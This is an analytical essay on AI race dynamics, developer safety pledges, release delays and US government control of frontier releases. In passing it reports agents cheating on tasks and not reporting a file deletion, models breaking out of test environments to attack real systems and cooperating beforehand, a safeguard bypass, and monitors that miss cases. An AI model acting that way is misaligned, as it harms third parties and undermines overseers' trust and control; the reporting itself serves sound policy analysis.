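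This result reverses mainly when there is a limit on performance. If developers are already building the most capable systems they can, they cannot turn extra safety into extra performance, so a breakthrough reduces the risk. A large enough breakthrough also reduces the risk, because it lets developers reach that limit with safety to spare. Regulation could have a similar effect by stopping developers from taking the extra risk. In the model, safety research can even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires such restrictive assumptions.

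Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good in the hands of reckless developers, who are already pushing ahead as fast as they can, and the least among moderately careful ones, who still have room to speed up. This is a reason to publish safety research widely, provided that reckless companies use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial pressure may lead them to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious companies may turn down profitable contracts and so lose revenue and investment. Reckless companies could then gain ground.

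That conclusion depends on safety being a commercial burden, but some safety work is a selling point. Anthropic argued in 2023 that methods for making models more helpful and honest also make them more valuable, so rivals have a commercial reason to copy those methods. But the methods can speed up the race by making AI more profitable. A developer is most at risk of losing ground when it takes precautions that customers never notice, such as delaying a release to run more tests.

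### Does one more developer speed up the race?

In his notes *Anthropic*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak criticises the company's 2023 statement for leaving out incentives. He argues that founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate AI development, and that Anthropic did not explain why it would resist them or how its actions would affect other laboratories. Anthropic did say that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. But rivals can respond to a competitor's products without reading its research.

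Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to estimate how competition affects the speed and danger of AI development. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A company that moves faster has a better chance of winning the market but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. In the model, with three companies racing, AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule requiring all three to use the same share of their computing power for this research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

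The 75% figure and the 18 months are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. Adding companies makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. These results count against a new company entering, but the model gives every company the same safety effort, so it leaves out the main benefit a safety-focused developer claims to bring.

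Gan's results also support the developers on one point. If a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less protection than it would from a common rule. A single company that left the race would probably not achieve much either. But a small effect is still more than none, as Glover argued. At racing speed, one extra month for the whole industry lowers the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model from 75% to about 73%. Devoting more computing power to safety is no substitute for a slower pace in the model. If every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to it, five times the baseline, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

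*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result suggests that a safety-focused developer that takes the lead may push the companies behind it to take more risks.

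This does not have to happen. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled races between states and found that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, less hostility makes the race safer. A leader that rivals trust to share the benefits could therefore be safer than an equally careful leader that they fear.

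*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises the risk of disaster, that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a developer that joins because others are racing gives them another reason to continue.

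Defenders can answer that the race is already under way, which is a better argument for staying in it than it was for entering. A company that started in 2021 added a competitor. If it closed today, its staff and customers would go to its rivals, some of them less careful, and those rivals would keep what they had learned from it. However, the company will find this argument more convincing every year, because the stronger it becomes, the more its rivals would gain from its departure. It therefore needs to say in advance what would make it stop.

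OpenAI's promise to help a rival close to AGI was a condition of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues found that merging teams is usually the most helpful way to reduce their number, and the promise would have done something similar at the most dangerous stage. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped the promise. In *Our principles*, which OpenAI published that month, Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He does not say what would trigger such a period or who would decide when it had begun.

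## What safety-focused AI developers have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised in writing to stop or slow down in certain circumstances, and both have since dropped or weakened their promises. They have also held back some of their models, set up unusual forms of ownership and let outsiders examine their work. A single company cannot meet the conditions on coverage and substitutes by itself, but it can decide who profits from its growth, how much outsiders can check and how hard its promises are to break.

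### Promises to stop

In 2018, OpenAI pledged to help a careful rival that came close to AGI, typically one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It left the details to future agreements and didn't say who would estimate the odds or judge whether the rival was careful enough. A company that believes it is the most responsible in its field will rarely find a rival that qualifies. OpenAI never acted on the pledge before dropping it in 2026. Euronews reports that Altman had recently compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted to share the technology so widely that nobody would hold the ring. The pledge would instead have put powerful systems in fewer hands.

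Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need, regardless of what rivals did. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original wording implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

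Anthropic's policy had some effect. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protections against theft and misuse when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. But it also changed the policy's requirements. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for such models, so that it no longer had to defend them against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That may be right, but a limit is weak if the seller can change it just before reaching it.

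Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February with a third version, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to by itself. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but it gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

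Anthropic's remaining promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

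| Promise | When the company would stop or wait | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Its models outgrow its safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's principles, April 2026 | A serious safety problem needs solving first, but OpenAI gives no trigger | Unclear |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all its rivals are careful and it is less careful than they are | Yes |

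Neither of Anthropic's two situations covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which commits it to very little. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

This has a reasonable defence. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead allows, so a promise to use its lead for caution is about the most a leader can keep. Gan's model also suggests that one company slowing down alone achieves little. But if every developer makes its caution conditional on the others, they can all be ready to slow down without any of them doing so.

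In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite accepts significant responsibility for the change. He says the company had always warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but that it was also responsible for the impression that those commitments were binding. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy replies that the earlier text read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated directly that its promise depended on rivals. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

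The critics have the stronger argument about the past, since a company that wants credit for a firm promise should also accept blame for abandoning it. But the new policy still has some value, because Anthropic now publishes safety goals and reports whether it has met them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, which was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early, but it set the goal and judged the result itself.

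Safe Superintelligence made the strictest promise. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024, saying that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* reports that he wanted to insulate the company from outside pressures. The company has kept this promise so far. As of 14 November 2026 it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch (2026).

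Although the company sells nothing, it still depends on investors, who will eventually want a return. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* puts its funding at about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026, for a staff of roughly 50. The company has also done nothing visible to influence others, because rivals cannot learn from safety research that it does not publish. Its promise limits sales but not development, so the company might still speed up the race if its research succeeds.

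### Releases held back

OpenAI's best-known attempt to hold back a model was in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable news articles. It feared that people would use the full version for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. It also lost control of the supply in August, when two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy they had trained themselves.

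OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own servers and selling access. This allowed it to cut off abusive customers. Many rivals later did the same, but this is weak evidence that they were copying OpenAI's caution, because selling access also made money.

Anthropic gave up much more with its first delay. It finished training an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and those already available had narrowed. By waiting, it probably lost the chance to be the first company with a famous chatbot. The delay held back the chatbot boom by about half a year at most, and no rival followed Anthropic's example.

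In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public and offered these organisations up to $100 million of free use. About a week later, OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model of its own to vetted defenders. This is better evidence of imitation than the earlier cases provide, though OpenAI had already been restricting some cybersecurity uses. Anthropic's restriction gave organisations time to make repairs but did not keep the capability from the public permanently. By the summer the company was selling Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's choices from June onwards are harder to interpret, because the US government forced it to withdraw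 its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

The latest delay applies to training as well as release. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better from theft and to improve its behaviour. The company said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

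Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half the lead over a rival three months behind. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. If a new model came every three months, the rule would keep the newest model out of that research about 15% of the time. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what its schedule would otherwise have been, and it is too early to tell whether rivals will slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

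OpenAI and Anthropic have acted together once. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to their recent findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. They announced no pause in the research. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes new limits meant to stop customers from using its models to find better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The limits also hinder honest researchers, who look for weaknesses to fix them. Because both companies accepted limits, neither lost much ground to the other. But the statement binds only two developers, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued the same month that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories or one country.

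### Who gains when sales grow

When OpenAI needed money for computing power in 2019, it set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI later explained that without a cap it might be tempted to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous.

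The Gothenburg system followed the same reasoning, but its limit on returns was far lower. At 5% a year, a shareholder in Gothenburg's spirits company would have needed 2,000 years to collect 100 times the stake. That company could reach its limit in an ordinary year, whereas an OpenAI investor still gained from every extra sale until OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in history. The cap might have mattered if OpenAI had built AGI and earned a fortune from it, but it gave investors no reason to prefer caution before then.

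OpenAI then removed the cap. Altman wrote to staff in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Nine months later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its policy. Both companies had limited themselves on the assumption that they would be well ahead, and weakened or dropped the limit when they were not. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on their value. Gioino links the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement to the same change.

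The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. The foundation is in much the same position as a Swedish town that paid for its parks and schools out of spirits profits. It can restrain the company, but it has less to spend on good causes if it does. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation had few members who could judge the company independently.

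Under OpenAI's old structure, the non-profit's directors had no duty to investors. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman for not being candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had not said that the dispute was about safety, so it does not show what would have happened if they had tried to stop a dangerous model. It does suggest that a board's legal authority over a company means little if the staff can move to a rival, especially when they have a financial stake in the company's growth.

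Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns, and in November 2026 it listed its shares on the stock market. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people who own no shares in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of its board. Like the salaried managers of Carlisle's state pubs, the trustees gain nothing from higher sales, but unlike those managers they do not run the business.

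The trust mostly advises on and monitors safety decisions. Under the current policy, Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, and they approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports and can request extra reviews. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether a model is safe enough. But if the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This gives people with no stake in sales a say when the company is most tempted to make excuses. However, the rules Anthropic described in 2023 would have let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without its consent.

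All of Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The pledge reduces what they can gain for themselves, but their causes still get more money if the company grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The delays of 2022 and 2026 support this claim, though he does not say how much the company has given up in total.

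### How safe are the models?

If safety-focused developers sell safer products, independent tests should find a difference. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

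The table shows some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
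| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-weight models from Nvidia and two Chinese developers were among the worst. The difference is large enough to matter to a customer choosing an agent. But a developer's mission explains only part of the gap, since Google's models alone range from 8% to 62.8%. A model's age, size and price may matter as much as who made it.

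The result of the entry test depends heavily on which model a customer would otherwise have used. If every instance of cheating is counted as equally harmful, GPT-6.2 Astra reduces total cheating when just over 1% of its use replaces Gemini 3.8 Flash. The threshold is 10% if it replaces Gemini 4 Neon instead. Claude Fable 5.2 would increase cheating whenever it replaced Astra. More reliable agents may also attract more work. If people gave Astra ten times as many tasks as they would have given Neon, total cheating would be the same.

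The tracker measures how often agents cheat but gives little information about how much damage they do. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more important ones. Anthropic's research from August 2026 provides some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, it found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model may behave well because it recognises a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the figures as minimum estimates because the monitor misses some cases.

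Gray Swan also has a link to OpenAI, the company at the top of its list. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later chaired its safety committee. This link is not evidence that the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its methods. But it keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

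#### What the outside reviewers found

METR, which assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, has examined Anthropic's claims about much larger risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company had not intended. The report said that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that their known faults were unlikely to do great harm, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

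Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. This is a serious criticism of the case for a safety-focused developer, since if the models are safe mainly because of their limited abilities, they will lose some of that protection as they improve.

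METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither. A reviewer under such terms has little reason to exaggerate problems, so METR's criticism is more convincing than praise would have been.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. A company that wants to avoid speeding up the race has good reason to keep its methods secret, but the public then has to take more on trust. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's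 Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy just before its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

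#### Harm from the laboratories

Some of the clearest real-world harm has come from AI models during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards on Anthropic's public models were off.

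Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the company's models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, and the fourth in a set of records that this search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. This is better feedback than most of the governments in the alcohol and gambling cases had, although it came only after the break-ins.

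OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had been communicating and cooperating beforehand. These incidents weaken the entry test, which counts harm per unit sold, because a developer can do damage before it sells anything. Holding back a release therefore removes only part of the danger, and Safe Superintelligence's promise not to sell would not prevent an accident of this kind.

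### What rivals copied

Amodei's strongest claim for Anthropic's influence is that the company has started a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few candidates have named a practice, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

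This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. The evidence is one chief executive's account of conversations he did not hear. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters. He also objects that Anthropic leads in both safety practices and models, so rivals that copy its practices also try to match its models. That does more harm than good if even the best current practices are inadequate.

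Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, and a dozen had done so by the end of 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

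Anthropic published its policy first, but that does not show that the others copied it. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Governments and researchers might have obtained similar documents without a safety-focused developer at the frontier. Still, Anthropic probably helped by showing that a company could publish such a policy and keep growing.

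Outside review has also spread. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic has since brought in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to do the same.

The weaker parts of the frameworks have spread too. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had already described its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if others adopted them. Anthropic began by setting a higher standard and drew some rivals towards it, but its 2026 policy is closer to these positions than its first policy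 was.

For their first two years, the frameworks were not binding, because each company could rewrite its own. California changed this slightly with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. They may still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause.

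## Government control over who may release frontier AI

An AI company cannot stop its rivals from releasing a dangerous model, but a government can, just as Swedish law prevents others from competing with Systembolaget. In 2026 the US government began intervening in the release of AI models, first through a voluntary scheme and then, within two weeks, by forcing a company to withdraw two products.

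### The order of June 2026

The scheme was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April because it was so good at finding software flaws. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets out the terms. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

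Anthropic released two versions of its next model a week later. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to selected organisations defending their own systems. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to give either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

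The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round the model's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. Anthropic then ran the Amazon test on older and weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

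Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. But if the results are right, attackers could easily find the same ability elsewhere, so the withdrawal can have prevented very little harm of the kind that prompted it. The government may have had other reasons that it did not disclose.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations that the government had approved, and Anthropic went on consulting officials about the rest. The government therefore kept informal control over release after the formal controls ended.

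Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Around 20 companies got access the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration agreed to a general launch on 8 July. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, but it complied because it thought doing so was the best route to a broad release.

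### A licence in practice

The table sets out what the federal government controlled by the end of 2026.

| Stage | Federal control | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the United States | None | |
| Testing before release | Government access for up to 30 days | No |
| First release | Requests to start with approved partners | No, but OpenAI complied |
| Use by foreign nationals | Export licence, applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Yes |
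| Training abroad | Limits on exports of advanced chips | Yes |
| Total use | None | |

Alcohol rules work by reducing how much people drink, whereas these controls delay outsiders' access to new models. They don't limit how much people use AI or stop American companies from training more dangerous models. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair their software, which was the purpose of Anthropic's own restrictions in April. It helps much less against accidents during testing, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The NSA's tests measure only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

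Observers on both the left and the right have called the result a licensing system. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the supposedly voluntary order was really compulsory approval. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the same case. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence but that together they do. Once the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, a request to OpenAI carried an implicit threat. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

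Conner is right about the effect, since OpenAI waited for permission that no law required. But a pub landlord can read the conditions of a licence and appeal if the authority revokes it. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but has not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

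The mandate is also fragile because a president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 AI order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a compulsory permit would need authority from either an existing statute, which the June order does not invoke, or a new one. Export control does rest on a statute, but it is poorly suited to this purpose because it applies to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

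### When the regulator is also a customer

The American government and Anthropic disagree about which harms to prevent, whereas Finland's brewers and health officials agreed that liver disease was a harm but disagreed about how to prevent it. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Secretary of War Pete Hegseth rejected the company's petition to change the designation.

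The courts have since disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

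The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army that relies on a supplier's software cannot let that supplier decide in the middle of a war which uses are acceptable, and that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. However, one of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out was surveillance of those same voters, and a government is a poor judge of limits on its own power. The American government also wants powerful AI for its armed forces, so it has an interest in the product it is supposed to restrain, as Swedish towns did when they earned money from spirits.

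The dispute also shows that one supplier's refusal achieves little. Conner points out that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

### How much escapes

Even if the US government restricts American releases, buyers can turn to models it does not control. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading models, though American companies publish open-weight models too. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), in The Rundown AI, reports that Amazon's new model passed 65% of tasks on the company's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost.

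A government can recall a model that runs on its developer's servers, as happened with Fable 5. Khawam notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can therefore work only at certain points in the supply chain. Preventing publication is legally difficult in the United States. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path.

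Rivals can also copy a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes a US official who sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

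The effect of delaying a release depends on whether Chinese developers work independently or learn mainly from American models' answers. Suppose that a Chinese open-weight model normally matches each new American model after six months, and the government delays the American release by one month. If the Chinese developers work independently, their model still arrives six months after the original release date, so the delay gives defenders a head start but does not keep the ability from attackers any longer. If they learn mainly from the American model's answers, they cannot begin until it is released, so their model arrives a month later. Copying therefore makes control before release more effective, although it weakens control afterwards.

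Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, and China might have lagged without the controls. But it is hard to believe that a country with so much electricity would choose to have so much less computing capacity.

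Some chips get through anyway. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules. China is also developing substitutes. DeepSeek says Huawei's chips already handle a substantial part of the traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in December. Running a finished model takes less advanced hardware than training a new one, so this is weaker evidence of China's ability to reach the frontier than training a model on Huawei's chips would be.

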